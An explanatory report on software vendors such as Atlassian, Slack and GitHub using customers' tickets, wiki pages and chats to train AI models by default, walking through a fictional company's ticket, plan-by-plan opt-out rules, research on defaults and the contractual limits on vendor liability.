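# Training AI models on organizations' internal workspace content by default

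## What workspace content is and how it becomes training data

Workspace content is what people write in the software their organization uses for tickets, wiki pages, chat and documents. Outside vendors run much of that software on their own servers. Atlassian, for instance, hosts Jira, where teams track work as tickets, and Confluence, a wiki. Salesforce owns Slack, a chat service. Each organization that uses such a service is a tenant, which shares the vendor's machines and code with other customers but sees only its own data.

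A vendor's software has to process this content to provide basic functions, such as searching a wiki. Some vendors now also use it to improve AI features for all customers, often under an opt-out default, where the use goes ahead until someone with authority turns it off. How much this matters to an organization depends on what its content contains and what kind of model is trained on it.

### One ticket and its wiki page

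Suppose a fictional company called Calder sells scheduling software to clinics. One of its Jira tickets is titled "Rota export fails for Northgate Clinics". The description gives the name and email address of the office manager at Northgate, a Calder customer. An engineer pastes the password for Northgate's database into a comment so that a colleague can investigate. The colleague replies that a patch would be wasted effort because offline mode will replace the export in March. Calder has told nobody outside the company about offline mode. Further down, someone has written that this is the third time Tom has closed the ticket without testing.

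The ticket links to a Confluence page about the export service. The page has restart instructions, a note on which of Calder's two customer lists to trust when they disagree, and the name of the person who approves changes on Fridays.

Workspace content sometimes includes passwords. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, traces about 28% of incidents to collaboration and productivity tools. SC Media, reporting on the same data, names Slack, Jira and Confluence, and adds that 91% of these incidents were rated high or critical in severity, compared with 86% for internal source code. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in these findings, and the 28% figure describes leaks in its own data rather than companies in general.

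Atlassian would divide the ticket's data into two categories. "In-app data" is what people typed, including the title, description and comments, the text of the Confluence page, and even the names of custom emoji and statuses. The other category is "metadata", which Atlassian's *What types of data does my organization contribute?* defines more broadly than most readers would guess. It includes numbers such as the ticket's effort estimate. It also includes scores and labels that Atlassian computes from the text (how readable a page is, how similar two pages are, whether a ticket is sales work), and phrases that recur across many customers' search queries, configuration settings and chats with Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant.

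### Four paths from the ticket to a model

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using examples. Software can make heavy use of a ticket without any model learning from it, as long as the ticket is not one of those examples.

The most visible use is retrieval. When a Calder employee asks the assistant why Northgate's export keeps failing, the software finds the ticket and the wiki page in Calder's content, sends their text to a language model with the question, and shows the answer. This doesn't change the model's weights. *How We Built Slack AI To Be Secure and Private*, published by Slack's engineers in April 2024, describes this design. To summarize a channel, Slack sends the messages and some instructions to an off-the-shelf model, which retains nothing. Slack fetches the messages with the access rights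 of the person asking. Atlassian explains that Rovo Chat, which runs partly on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also leaves out pages that the person cannot open. So the pasted password could appear in an answer, but only for an employee who could already open the ticket. Slack's engineers acknowledged that longer requests take longer to answer and that the design requires a model that accepts a lot of text at once.

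Usage statistics measure things such as how fast a site runs or which features people use, and don't include the text people write. Atlassian's *Sharing usage data in Data Center* describes how this works for products that customers run on their own machines. Administrators choose a basic set of data, a fuller one that adds feature usage, or none, and Atlassian collects no content. Product managers can use the totals to decide what to build without training a model, though a vendor could also train one on the same data. Atlassian calls this data "metadata". In its cloud settings, that word also covers phrases that people typed, so an administrator who knows it from Data Center could easily misread it there.

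Training a search or recommendation model changes the model itself, which many tenants usually share. These models rank items and make suggestions, such as which ticket to list first or which channel to join. How much of Calder's ticket can end up in the model depends on what data the vendor uses to train it. Slack (2025), in a post first published in May 2024, gives harmless examples: the time of the last message in a channel, the number of interactions between two people, and the number of words that a channel's name shares with the user's other channels. Reduced to this kind of data, the ticket might become "opened four times, two words in common with the query", which leaves out the password.

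According to Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs*, keywords that recur in many customers' searches may help train its search models. "Vacation policy" would be included, but "Northgate rota" should be excluded as too rare. For in-app data, which is the ticket's actual wording, Atlassian's examples describe only what users will notice. Rovo might offer to create a work item, or recognize that "ML" means maximum load at a manufacturer and machine learning at a software firm. The examples don't specify which kind of model learns this or how much of the text it learns from.

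Fine-tuning a generative model, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data, can carry over the most of the ticket's content. A language model learns by guessing the next word from the text before it, and training adjusts its weights to make the right word likelier. The model is therefore trained to predict the password, offline mode and the remark about Tom, unless the vendor has filtered them out first. Whether it could later repeat them has to be measured. Without waiting for such a measurement, Slack's engineers decided in 2024 that they could not give strong enough guarantees against leaks between workspaces, and they did not train generative models on customers' data. GitHub, the code-hosting service, has since begun to train the models behind Copilot, its coding assistant, on what some users type into it.

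One feature can combine several of these uses. According to Slack's guide to its data usage, a generative model that never trains on customers' data writes the search answers, and a shared predictive model trained on aggregate data from many customers ranks the results. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that its chatbot isn't trained on anyone's messages while using customer data to train another model in the same search feature.

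### Why vendors want this text

Public text mostly records finished work, such as articles, manuals and released code. It has much less on how a complaint leads to a fix or who can approve that fix. A product meant to do office work needs examples of office work, and some AI developers pay for them. Startups that are closing down have sold their old chats and emails, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*.

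There is some evidence for the shortage. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of workplace tasks for AI agents, found the lowest success rates in data science, administration and finance, where many models completed no tasks. Agents did better at software engineering, which most people would find harder. The paper attributed this partly to the abundance of public training data about software, whereas administrative and financial records are kept inside companies. But it also attributed the low scores to the agents' trouble with documents, conversation and complicated office software, and those agents are now two years old.

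*Era by Eon* (2026) tested twelve agents on questions about a company's data. When they could run code, the strongest agents answered nearly every question that required only computation, but they had trouble identifying which record the company relies on. When a field on a customer record named the authoritative system, Claude Fable 5.1 found it in every run. Two other questions had no such marker, and the agent had to notice, for example, that one project had stopped changing on a certain day. On those two questions, the twelve agents together gave one correct answer in 72 runs.

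Calder's note about which customer list to trust is this kind of knowledge, and a vendor would understandably want thousands of pages like it. Training on other companies' pages might teach a model to check for stale records, but the information about which list Calder trusts has to come from Calder's own page, and retrieval can fetch that page without any training. So although the benchmark is good evidence that agents miss this knowledge, it is much weaker evidence that training on everyone's content would supply it.

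The vendors describe the gains in general terms. In *Understand data contribution*, Atlassian promises smarter assistants, faster workflows and predictive insights, but gives no measurements. GitHub was more specific, writing that acceptance of Copilot's suggestions rose in several programming languages after it trained on Microsoft employees' Copilot sessions, though it also gave no figures.

Slack wrote that any single customer who opts out of training should notice little difference, but that its models tend to get worse as more customers opt out. Customers who opt out keep all product features, and the same is true at GitHub. So if the vendors are right about the benefit of training, an organization that opts out still gets most of it and loses some tuning to its own team's habits. Calder therefore has only a weak reason to contribute, although vendors have good reason to want many customers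 to do so.

### Slack in May 2024

Confusion between these uses became a public dispute in May 2024, when users noticed a sentence in Slack's *Privacy Principles*: "To develop AI/ML models, our systems analyze Customer Data". Customer Data included messages and files. To opt out, a workspace owner had to email Slack's support team with a set subject line and wait for a confirmation. The Stack found identical wording in archived copies from October 2023 and said that, as a Slack customer itself, it could not recall any clear notice. But Slack had launched a generative product, Slack AI, in February 2024, and readers connected the sentence to it.

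The security chiefs who spoke to a reporter for SecurityWeek's *User Outcry as Slack Scrapes Customer Data for AI Model Training* weren't surprised by the practice. They objected that customers had to do the work of refusing. So did the engineer and writer Gergely Orosz, whom ITPro's *Slack refutes claims that customer data is used to train AI models* quotes as calling it "unacceptable" that Slack did not opt paying organizations out by default. (Orosz called the arrangement "automatic opt-in", and SecurityWeek "opt-in by default". Both meant an opt-out default, and the muddle persists.)

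Slack replied on 17 May that it trained only non-generative models, using numbers derived from activity, and that no customer data trained the language models in Slack AI. It admitted that its principles had been unclear. Slack engineer Aaron Maurer explained that the policy dated from search and recommendation work that began years before Slack AI, as the journalist Ashley Belanger reported in a passage reproduced in *Slack AI Privacy* (2024). By 20 May, Stanford University IT was assuring the university's users in *Slack's Data Privacy* (2024) that the viral claim about Slack AI was wrong.

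Many users were mistaken about Slack AI. They had heard that Slack was training a chatbot, but it was training ranking models. Users were right, however, to complain that Slack trained shared models by default on data drawn from their workspaces. Slack's reply also overstated its case a little. It said that its models "do not access message content", while the revised version of its *Privacy Principles* still described emoji suggestions that use a message's content and sentiment. Both statements can be true only if an outside model, which Slack has not trained on messages, reads the message and passes on a classification.

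Under the 2026 version of Slack's *Privacy Principles*, Slack still analyzes Customer Data, now for what it calls predictive models, and customers can still opt out by email. Slack will train generative models on Customer Data only if the customer affirmatively opts in. In 2024 Slack promised that shared models could not "learn, memorize, or be able to reproduce" customer data, but now it promises only that they cannot reproduce it. It also used to deny that its search models learned from the underlying text of queries and results, and now it denies only that they can reproduce either one. Both changes weaken Slack's assurances, because a model can learn from text that it cannot reproduce.

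Slack's other documents don't quite agree with this one. Its usage guide says of several shared predictive models that no Customer Data is used to train them. Under Slack's supplemental terms, however, the customer instructs Salesforce to process Customer Data "to train models" for services the customer can use. Perhaps Slack does not count numbers derived from messages as Customer Data, which would reconcile the guide with the principles, but a customer who cares should get that in writing. Slack has also narrowed its use of the word "AI", which in its *AI Principles* covers only features built on language models, while the ranking models are classed as "machine learning".

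The claim "Slack trains AI on your data" was therefore true or false in 2024 depending on what the speaker meant by "AI" and "data". A useful question to a vendor specifies the material (the text itself or numbers computed from it), the kind of model, and which tenants will use it.

### The shift of 2026 and the checks that follow

Two large vendors widened their use of customers' data in 2026. Since 24 April, GitHub has trained its models on Copilot interactions from users on its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Atlassian previously used a customer's content only to improve that customer's own experience. Since 17 August, it has used contributed data to improve its products for all customers, according to its *Data practices built for responsible AI*.

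For an organization with tickets like Calder's, that leaves eight things to check, in this order:

1. What its plan contributes by default, and who can refuse.
2. What the contract lets the vendor do with confidential content.
3. What data protection law requires, and what rules apply when a vendor changes its terms.
4. Whether the content still reveals the organization once the vendor has removed people's names.
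5. How much of such text a model memorizes.
6. Whether one tenant's content can reach another.
7. What stays in a trained model after the organization withdraws.
8. What the model learns from the way the organization works.

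## Finding out what your plan contributes and who can refuse

The first check takes a few minutes for someone with the right access. Atlassian's controls are in Atlassian Administration, under Security > Data contribution, and only an organization admin can change them. Atlassian uses "organization" to mean an administrative account that holds a group of apps and their users, and one company can have several.

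### Atlassian's defaults by plan

What the admin finds there depends on the plan. These are the defaults in Atlassian's *Data contribution settings*:

| Highest active plan | Metadata | Can an admin refuse? | In-app data | Can an admin change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | On | No | On | Yes |
| Standard | On | No | On | Yes |
| Premium | On | No | Off | Yes |
| Enterprise | On | Yes | Off | Yes |

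Some press coverage did not distinguish between the two types of data. The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* reported that only the highest-paying users could opt out. This is true of metadata, but an admin can turn off in-app data contribution on any plan, including Free. The headline also wrongly implies that the top plan is excluded by default, when Enterprise customers contribute metadata until an admin turns it off.

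UC Today's *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* kept the two types of data apart but described metadata as signals about how teams work "rather than the content they create". That description fits much of the metadata, such as the end date of a sprint (a fixed period of work) or a help desk's promised response time. It doesn't fit the recurring phrases that Atlassian also counts as metadata, because they include words that people typed. One of Atlassian's examples is "Laptop repair ticket", a name that customers gave to their own ticket type.

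Suppose Calder, the scheduling company, is on the Standard plan and turns in-app data off. Atlassian then stops using the wording of Calder's tickets to improve the product for others. It still uses scores and labels computed from that wording, and phrases that both Calder's staff and many other customers use. Atlassian says the scores and labels don't reveal health, location, workforce or financial information, and that it omits rare phrases. Calder has to rely on those filters because it can't refuse these uses.

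Atlassian says it may also use contributed metadata to fine-tune open-source models on its own infrastructure, to improve the responses customers get. This appears in the body of a support article titled "Rovo and Atlassian Intelligence customer data is not used for AI model training", which was last updated four days before the new policy took effect. The title is accurate only about outside AI providers, which receive no customer data for training.

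### Customers and apps that Atlassian leaves out

Atlassian takes neither type of data from some customers. Atlassian's *Data contribution settings availability* lists them:

- organizations that control their own encryption keys ("customer-managed keys" or "bring your own key")
- organizations on Atlassian Government Cloud or Atlassian Isolated Cloud
- organizations "with HIPAA compliance" (HIPAA is the US law that protects health records)
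- certain other government and financial services customers.

In these organizations the setting is off and the admin can't turn it on. Atlassian applies the government exclusion to any cloud organization associated with a government entity, but it takes data from schools and universities, including government-run ones. Atlassian doesn't define "certain" financial customers, so a bank can check its settings page to see whether it's excluded.

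Customers with a legal duty of confidentiality may not be on the list. Liam (2026), in *How can a free-tier healthcare organization opt out of Data Contribution*, wrote on Atlassian's forum for a dental practice that was subject to HIPAA and used the free version of Confluence. The practice didn't consent and couldn't find the setting, possibly because he wrote in April and Atlassian was rolling the controls out gradually until 19 May. The exclusion for customers "with HIPAA compliance" may not help, because the phrase sounds like a status of the Atlassian account, which a dentist on a free plan may not have even though HIPAA applies to the practice. Such a customer can turn in-app data off itself, but for metadata it would need Atlassian to confirm that the exclusion applies.

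The policy also covers only some apps. In early December 2026, Atlassian still listed Jira, Confluence, Jira Service Management (its help-desk product) and the "platform apps" that come with them, such as Rovo, Home and Goals. It doesn't use data from Loom, Trello, Bitbucket, Marketplace add-ons or the Data Center products that customers run themselves. Atlassian promises to notify customers when settings for another app become available, and an admin who has already dealt with Jira's settings will need to read that notice too.

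### Rules that catch people out

The default depends on the highest active plan anywhere in the organization, including trials. In one of Atlassian's examples, a customer has Confluence on Free, Jira on Standard and Jira Product Discovery on Premium. The Premium subscription sets the default to off for in-app data in all three. Two organizations on the same Jira plan can have different defaults because of another product that only one of them uses.

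When a customer adds an app, Atlassian waits 30 days before using its data. But it starts using data from a new space (a section of an app that belongs to one team or project) as soon as someone creates the space in an existing app. An admin who leaves the main setting on and excludes sensitive spaces one by one may therefore exclude a space too late. If Calder opens a space for a possible acquisition on Monday and the admin excludes it on Thursday, Atlassian can use its pages until then. An admin can instead turn the main setting off and include chosen spaces, so that a space the admin forgets contributes none of its text.

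Exclusions by app have a similar gap. The platform apps have no setting of their own and follow the main one. An admin who leaves the main setting on but excludes Jira and Confluence should still expect Rovo conversations and data from Rovo's browser extension to be contributed. Some connectors to other vendors' tools can also bring in data from those tools. The Data contribution page lists the connectors that have settings, and an admin can exclude them there.

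Turning AI features off doesn't stop a company from contributing data. The AI switch controls which apps offer AI to their users, while the contribution settings control what Atlassian may use to improve its products for everyone. A company that turns Rovo off may therefore still contribute the text of its tickets. Companies can also turn off in-app data contribution and keep using Rovo. Turning AI off for one app doesn't keep AI features from using its data, because they can use data from every app on a site if AI is on for any of them.

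Moving to a cheaper plan usually leaves the settings unchanged, but a customer that refused to contribute metadata on Enterprise loses that choice when it leaves the plan. Atlassian turns metadata contribution on, sends a notice, and waits 30 days before using the data. The customer can review its other settings in that time, but it can't keep the refusal without Enterprise. A finance department that downgrades to save money on Jira licenses could therefore reverse the legal department's decision without knowing about it.

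### A trial and a second organization

Say Calder has 40 employees and uses the Standard plan for both Jira and Confluence. Before any trial, it contributes in-app data unless the admin has turned that off, and it contributes metadata whatever the admin does.

Calder then starts a trial of Jira Premium, which becomes its highest active plan. The default for in-app data is now off across the whole organization, including Confluence, which is still on Standard. It is less clear whether a setting that was already on turns off. In Atlassian's example of a Premium trial, in-app data is off. But Atlassian also says it keeps customers' selections "wherever possible" when they change plans, and it doesn't say whether a default that nobody changed counts as a selection.

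When the trial ends, Standard is the highest plan again. Atlassian then gives customers 30 days to review their settings before it uses data "according to your new settings", which suggests that in-app data might go back on. But Atlassian also promises not to replace a customer's settings with the cheaper plan's defaults after a downgrade, which suggests the data would stay off. The second reading seems more likely, but Calder doesn't have to rely on it. If the admin turns the setting off by hand before the trial starts, the refusal is clearly a selection rather than a default, and the admin can check the settings page on the day the trial ends to see whether it is still off. Calder contributes metadata before, during and after the trial, because neither Standard nor Premium lets it refuse.

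The second case is an advertising agency with two Atlassian organizations. It keeps its own finance and staff pages in one, which is on the Premium plan. An account manager set up the other on the Free plan years ago for client projects, and it now holds launch dates and draft campaigns that clients expect the agency to keep secret. Each organization has its own settings, so in-app data is off by default for the agency's own pages but on for its clients' material. An admin who checks only the first organization won't see that in-app data is on in the second.

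An admin can turn in-app data off on the Free plan, so the remedy costs nothing. The hard part is finding every organization that staff have created and someone in each who still has admin rights. If agency staff also work in a client's organization, the client's admin decides what happens to the text they write there.

### GitHub's split between personal and business accounts

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, divides its plans differently. Its opt-out default of 24 April 2026 applies to Copilot's personal plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) but not to Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise. Individuals can opt out under "Privacy" in their own settings. Anyone who had already stopped GitHub from collecting this data for product improvement stayed opted out.

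Besides the questions people type, the data includes suggestions that a developer accepts or edits, the code around the cursor, comments and documentation, file names, the structure of the repository (the project's store of code), and ratings of Copilot's answers. GitHub may share this data with its corporate affiliates, including Microsoft, but not with outside AI providers for their own training.

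GitHub says it doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", a phrase it chose deliberately to refer to the stored copy. But when a developer opens a private file and asks Copilot for help, Copilot processes code from that file, and GitHub may train on that code. A developer who uses Copilot all day could expose a good part of a private project this way.

The risk for an employer comes from employees who use personal plans. If one of Calder's engineers pays for Copilot Pro and uses it to fix the rota export, the engineer's privacy setting determines whether GitHub may train on Calder's code. GitHub's announcement excludes data from repositories that an enterprise owns, which should help larger employers. A small firm that keeps its code under an employee's personal account doesn't get this protection. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires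 staff who work on the university's code to use its Business or Enterprise licenses. They may use a personal plan only with training turned off and written approval in advance.

With Atlassian, an administrator makes the decision about training for every employee, while GitHub leaves it to the individual user, even where the code belongs to someone else.

### What other vendors take by default

GitHub wrote that its approach "aligns with established industry practices", and for individual accounts the comparison holds. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the same change at Anthropic, which had trained on consumers' conversations only if they opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) applies the change to Claude Free, Pro and Max accounts, including when they are used with the coding tool Claude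 Code. The change doesn't apply to Claude for Work, Government and Education, or to software that uses Claude through Anthropic's API. An employer whose staff use their own Claude accounts for work has the same problem as one whose staff use their own Copilot plans.

Business accounts are mostly different. Microsoft says that customers' prompts, responses and data in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, aren't used to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that such assistants run on. It makes the same promise about prompts and responses in Copilot Chat for work and school accounts. Google says it won't use a Workspace customer's content to train generative models outside that customer's domain without permission. Under the terms of Notion, which makes a wiki and document tool, customers' use of Notion AI doesn't give the company the right to train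 its models on their data, and its contracts forbid its AI suppliers to do so. A customer's Notion plan affects how long some suppliers may keep the data, which is a separate question from training.

In August 2023, users objected to Zoom terms that seemed to let the company train AI on their meetings. Zoom then rewrote the terms to say that it would not use audio, video, chat, screen sharing or attachments to train its own or anyone else's AI models. That wording is more than three years old, so a customer who relies on it should check that it is still in the terms.

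An administrator should read more than one help page, because a company's answer on training can depend on the type of content. In April 2026, the French company Mistral AI said on one page that it did not train on Team customers' conversations with its assistant. But in *Are my uploaded documents used for training?*, it said that it did train on documents the same customers uploaded to a library. On both pages, it mentioned a right to opt out for the Free, Pro and Student plans but not for Team. An uploaded contract may well be more sensitive than a question about it, so a Team customer should ask Mistral in writing which answer applies and how to refuse.

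Atlassian looks like an outlier next to these promises partly because the vendors are talking about different kinds of models. Microsoft's promise concerns foundation models and Google's concerns generative ones, and neither covers the smaller models that rank results or correct spelling. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* says that the company may use anonymized or aggregated interactions, such as a user's rejection of a spelling suggestion, to improve spam protection, spell check and autocomplete.

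Slack similarly distinguishes Customer Data, such as messages and files, from "usage information", which it says it uses in the shared models for recommendations, autocomplete and spam detection. The email opt-out is worded to cover Customer Data, so a customer who wants usage information excluded too should name it in the request.

Atlassian's compulsory metadata is therefore best compared with Google's interaction data and Slack's usage information. It still goes further than Google or Slack describes, because it includes phrases from searches and chats and may be used in fine-tuning. Atlassian differs more clearly in its treatment of in-app data. On its two cheaper plans, it allows itself by default to use the text of tickets and pages to improve its products for everyone, though it hasn't specified which kinds of model it will train on that text. Microsoft, Google and Notion don't by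 default allow themselves to use a business customer's documents to train generative models for everyone.

### How much a default decides

Every Atlassian customer can refuse to contribute in-app data, but research on defaults gives reason to doubt that admins reliably change settings they dislike. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked people who took an online health survey whether they would accept notices of further surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to receive the notices, while 96% ended up on the list when they had to tick a box to refuse them.

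Such a gap doesn't show which group got what it wanted. Johnson and Goldstein (2003) tested this with organ donation in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*. They asked people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. Of those asked, 42% agreed when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose. On this question, the opt-out default came close to what people chose when they had to decide, while the opt-in default left out many who would have chosen to donate.

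Admins might accept or refuse training on ticket data, and a vendor could find out by asking a sample of them a yes-or-no question with no answer preselected. Neither Atlassian's FAQs nor GitHub's announcement includes results from such a survey or the share of customers who have opted out. Without survey results, a vendor can't assume that every customer who left the setting alone agreed.

Defaults don't always have such large effects. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with about 74,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Roughly, if half of a group would choose an option without a default, an effect of that size would raise the share to about three quarters. A few of the studies found no effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. Effects were larger in consumer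 choices and when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

The people in these studies mostly chose for themselves and on the spot, whereas an admin chooses for an organization and had months of notice from Atlassian. Large companies also have staff whose job is to read such notices and object, so the default probably has less effect on the Enterprise plan. In a firm of 40 people, the admin may be an engineer who looks after Jira part-time and may overlook the notice among other vendor emails. If so, the default has the most effect on the plans where Atlassian has set in-app data to on. This is a guess about how small firms work, which Atlassian could check against its own records.

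### Whether refusal should depend on price

Atlassian's default for in-app data changes at the Premium plan, but a customer can override it by changing one setting. Only customers on Enterprise, the most expensive plan, can refuse to contribute metadata. Anyone else who wants to refuse has to upgrade to Enterprise or leave Atlassian.

Customers benefit from a shared model even if they contribute nothing to it, so each one does best by refusing while the others take part. If enough of them refuse, the model has too little to learn from and everyone loses. A vendor could therefore reasonably make a small, well-filtered contribution a condition of using the service. This reasoning applies to every customer, so it doesn't justify exempting the largest ones, whose data would presumably be among the most useful.

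The usual reason for exempting some plans is that cheap plans need a subsidy. A free plan costs money to run, and data may be part of what its users give in return. This argument works fairly well for the Free plan but less well for Standard and Premium, whose customers pay and still can't refuse to contribute metadata. GitHub's policy also weakens the argument, since people on the free version of Copilot can refuse training and keep the product. GitHub may be able to offer this choice because few people will change the default, in which case most free users would still supply data in return for the product.

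A commercial explanation fits the facts better. Large customers have lawyers, regulators and the power to take a big contract elsewhere, so Atlassian has to let them refuse. Small customers seldom have that power. This is ordinary business practice, but it means that the right to refuse depends on bargaining power, which has little to do with how sensitive a customer's data is.

Honicon, an Atlassian partner company, makes the objection with the examples of a small law firm on Standard that keeps client matters in Jira and a charity whose tickets contain information about vulnerable people. Both must act to protect that text, while a corporation with less sensitive data is protected by default because it can afford Enterprise. Honicon calls this "data protection as a premium feature". This slightly overstates the contrast, because the default already changes at Premium and the corporation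 contributes metadata until it opts out. The main point still holds, because a five-lawyer firm may have more confidential information per page than a supermarket chain, yet it gets the weaker default and the weaker rights.

The defaults also affect whose work Atlassian trains on. If most admins leave the setting alone, the ticket and page text in Atlassian's datasets will come mainly from customers on Free and Standard, and larger customers will get the resulting features without supplying any text. Small firms might benefit, since the features would be tuned to work like theirs, but Atlassian hasn't published the measurements that would show this.

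Even on the most expensive plan, some of the people who bear the risk can't change the setting. Calder's admin chooses for Tom, whose colleague complained about him in a ticket, and for the office manager at Northgate, who has probably never heard of the setting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, takes the position in its guide *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that people should always be able to opt out of training. Atlassian falls short of that standard for metadata on three of its four plans. For in-app data, administrators can always opt out, but other people can't.

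Giving each person named in a ticket a choice would be hard, since one ticket can mention a dozen people and half of them may have no account. Atlassian could answer most of the objections about price with two simpler changes: asking every admin for a yes or no on in-app data, with neither preselected, and letting every plan refuse metadata. Admins would still be deciding for other people, and some admins are not free to choose every option on the settings page. If Calder has promised to keep Northgate's information confidential, that promise may already rule out leaving in-app data on.

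## Checking what the contract lets the vendor do with confidential content

Whether Calder may leave the in-app data setting on depends on what Atlassian has promised Calder and what Calder has promised clients such as Northgate. Atlassian's promises are in several documents. The Customer Agreement is the main contract, a data processing addendum covers how Atlassian handles customers' data, and separate AI Terms cover generative features. Many software vendors divide their contracts similarly.

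### The promise that Atlassian dropped

Atlassian's clearest promise, in section 2.1 of the AI Terms that took effect on 7 October 2025, was not to use "Input or Output" to "train or improve the AI Offerings across customers" (Atlassian, 2025). Input meant anything a customer gave or made available to a generative feature, and Output meant what the feature returned. Atlassian also had to stop its subcontractors from using either to improve their own models.

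That didn't cover tickets and pages that no AI feature had processed, but the addendum did. Its October 2025 version (Atlassian, 2025) let Atlassian process customer data to "provide and improve the Products" for that customer, and didn't list improving them for anyone else as a purpose. On Atlassian's forum, a customer, Jason M_ (2026), quoted this clause in *Atlassian Enables Default Customer Data Collection to Train AI* and called it "dangerously broad". His quotation ended just before the words "for Customer", which limited the clause in the way he wanted.

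On 17 August 2026 Atlassian changed the AI Terms, the Customer Agreement, the addendum and its privacy policy together. The new permission is in section 6.2 of Schedule 1 to the addendum, where Atlassian (2026) undertakes to "de-identify and aggregate Customer Data" and may then use the result to improve its cloud products "generally". Section 6.1 now allows improvements "for Customer only". The "only" is new, and a reader who stopped at this apparent concession would miss the new right in section 6.2. Customers should also check what has become of both promises in section 2.1 of the current AI Terms, because those terms take priority over the main agreement on the subject they cover.

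### How Atlassian can use text that it must keep confidential

Atlassian may use Calder's tickets to improve products for other companies, even though the tickets are confidential. Section 16.1 of the Customer Agreement in force since 1 October (Atlassian, 2026) treats all customer data as the customer's confidential information, but section 16.2 lets whoever receives confidential information use it to "exercise its rights in this Agreement". One of those rights, in section 4.1, is to process customer data for the purposes in Schedule 1 of the addendum, including the one in section 6.2.

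The definition of "De-identified and Aggregated Data" limits this right. Customer data qualifies if nobody could reasonably use it to identify "an individual data subject", learn something about one or trace the data back to one. In privacy law, a "data subject" is the person whom data describes, so a company doesn't count as one.

Calder's ticket shows that this definition protects complaints about staff better than it protects an unannounced product. Atlassian would have to remove the office manager's name and email address, and anything that lets a reader connect the complaint about untested work with Tom. The statement that offline mode will replace the export in March doesn't identify anyone, so Atlassian could keep it under the definition as written. It could probably keep the password for Northgate's database too, unless it filters out passwords for some other reason.

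Calder can argue that Atlassian must aggregate the data as well as de-identify it, and that one company's launch date is not an aggregate in the ordinary sense of the word. But the definition sets no minimum number of customers. Honicon quotes Atlassian as aggregating "at the customer level", which would keep each company as a separate unit. In its FAQs, Atlassian describes search keywords as "aggregated across customers", which would combine data from different companies. A court might well choose the reading that protects Calder, but Calder would have to go to court to find out.

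The wording of section 6.2 also helps Calder somewhat. Atlassian has the right only "in accordance with applicable data contribution" functions, so when an admin turns in-app data off, Atlassian loses permission to use that text for other customers. The definition also treats de-identified data as a kind of customer data, so it seems to remain confidential, and section 6.2 allows Atlassian to use it but doesn't mention disclosing it. If a shared model's output revealed offline mode to another tenant, Calder could argue that Atlassian had disclosed a secret without permission. Atlassian could reply that an improved product will inevitably show customers some of what it has learned. Both arguments are reasonable, and the agreement doesn't settle which is right.

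A vendor can assure customers that they own their data and still train on it. Under section 13, for example, Calder owns its data and Atlassian owns its products, including any improvements to them.

### Promises about companies in the documentation

Atlassian's FAQs go further than the contract by describing a protection for companies that section 6.2 lacks. The filter for rare phrases also covers phrases and topics extracted from in-app data, and Atlassian says the results are "no longer associated with individual customers". For other uses of in-app data, Atlassian promises de-identification, aggregation and controls against re-identification, but doesn't say in the FAQs that it will remove a company's rare facts.

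It is also uncertain whether a customer could enforce these promises. In section 11.1, Atlassian warrants that its products will work substantially as described in the "Documentation", which it defines as the usage guidelines and technical documentation on its support site. The support site covers data contribution, and there Atlassian repeats that it de-identifies and aggregates the data first. The FAQs are elsewhere on Atlassian's website. A customer could argue that the warranty covers everything on the support pages, but Atlassian could argue that it covers only how Jira works for the customer, not how Atlassian trains its models.

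Even a customer that won this argument would get little. It must make a claim within 30 days of discovering the problem, and it's hard to see how anyone outside Atlassian would discover that a filter had let a rare phrase through. Atlassian would try to fix the fault. If that proved impracticable, either side could end the subscription and the customer would get back its unused prepaid fees, but the warranty offers no other remedy.

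Atlassian can also edit its support pages more freely than its contract, because the clause on notice of changes covers the agreement, its policies, the product-specific terms and the addendum, but not those pages. A salesperson's assurance is weaker still, because under section 20.6 the written agreement supersedes any other agreement on the same subject.

### What a breach is worth

Suppose a supplier of car parts pays Atlassian $20,000 a year. Its Jira tickets describe a carmaker's unreleased model. These are the most it could recover from Atlassian:

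| What goes wrong | Limit | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Atlassian breaks the agreement, including its duty to keep customer data confidential | $20,000 | 14.2 |
| Atlassian breaches its security obligations, causing an unauthorized disclosure | $40,000 | 14.4 |
| Either happens on a free or trial product | $100 | 17.4 |

The limit is the amount the customer paid for the affected products in the 12 months before the problem began. If the customer paid $20,000 in that period, but only $8,000 of it was for Confluence and the problem affected only Confluence, the limit is $8,000. For ordinary claims, Section 14.1 also excludes lost profits and indirect losses, which would probably be most of the damage from a leaked product plan.

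If a security breach causes a disclosure, Atlassian's liability is limited to twice the year's fees or $5 million, whichever is less, and the ban on claiming lost profits doesn't apply. The $100 limit is the main concern for the advertising agency that keeps clients' launch dates in a free Atlassian organization, and it also applies to trials. A company that tries Jira Premium may get a more private default during the trial but may recover almost nothing for that product if Atlassian breaks its promises.

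Contracts often remove the limit on liability for breaches of confidentiality. Section 14.3 of Atlassian's contract does this for both parties but makes an exception for claims about customer data. A customer that leaks Atlassian's source code can therefore face unlimited liability, while Atlassian's liability for leaking the customer's tickets stays within the limits in the contract's table.

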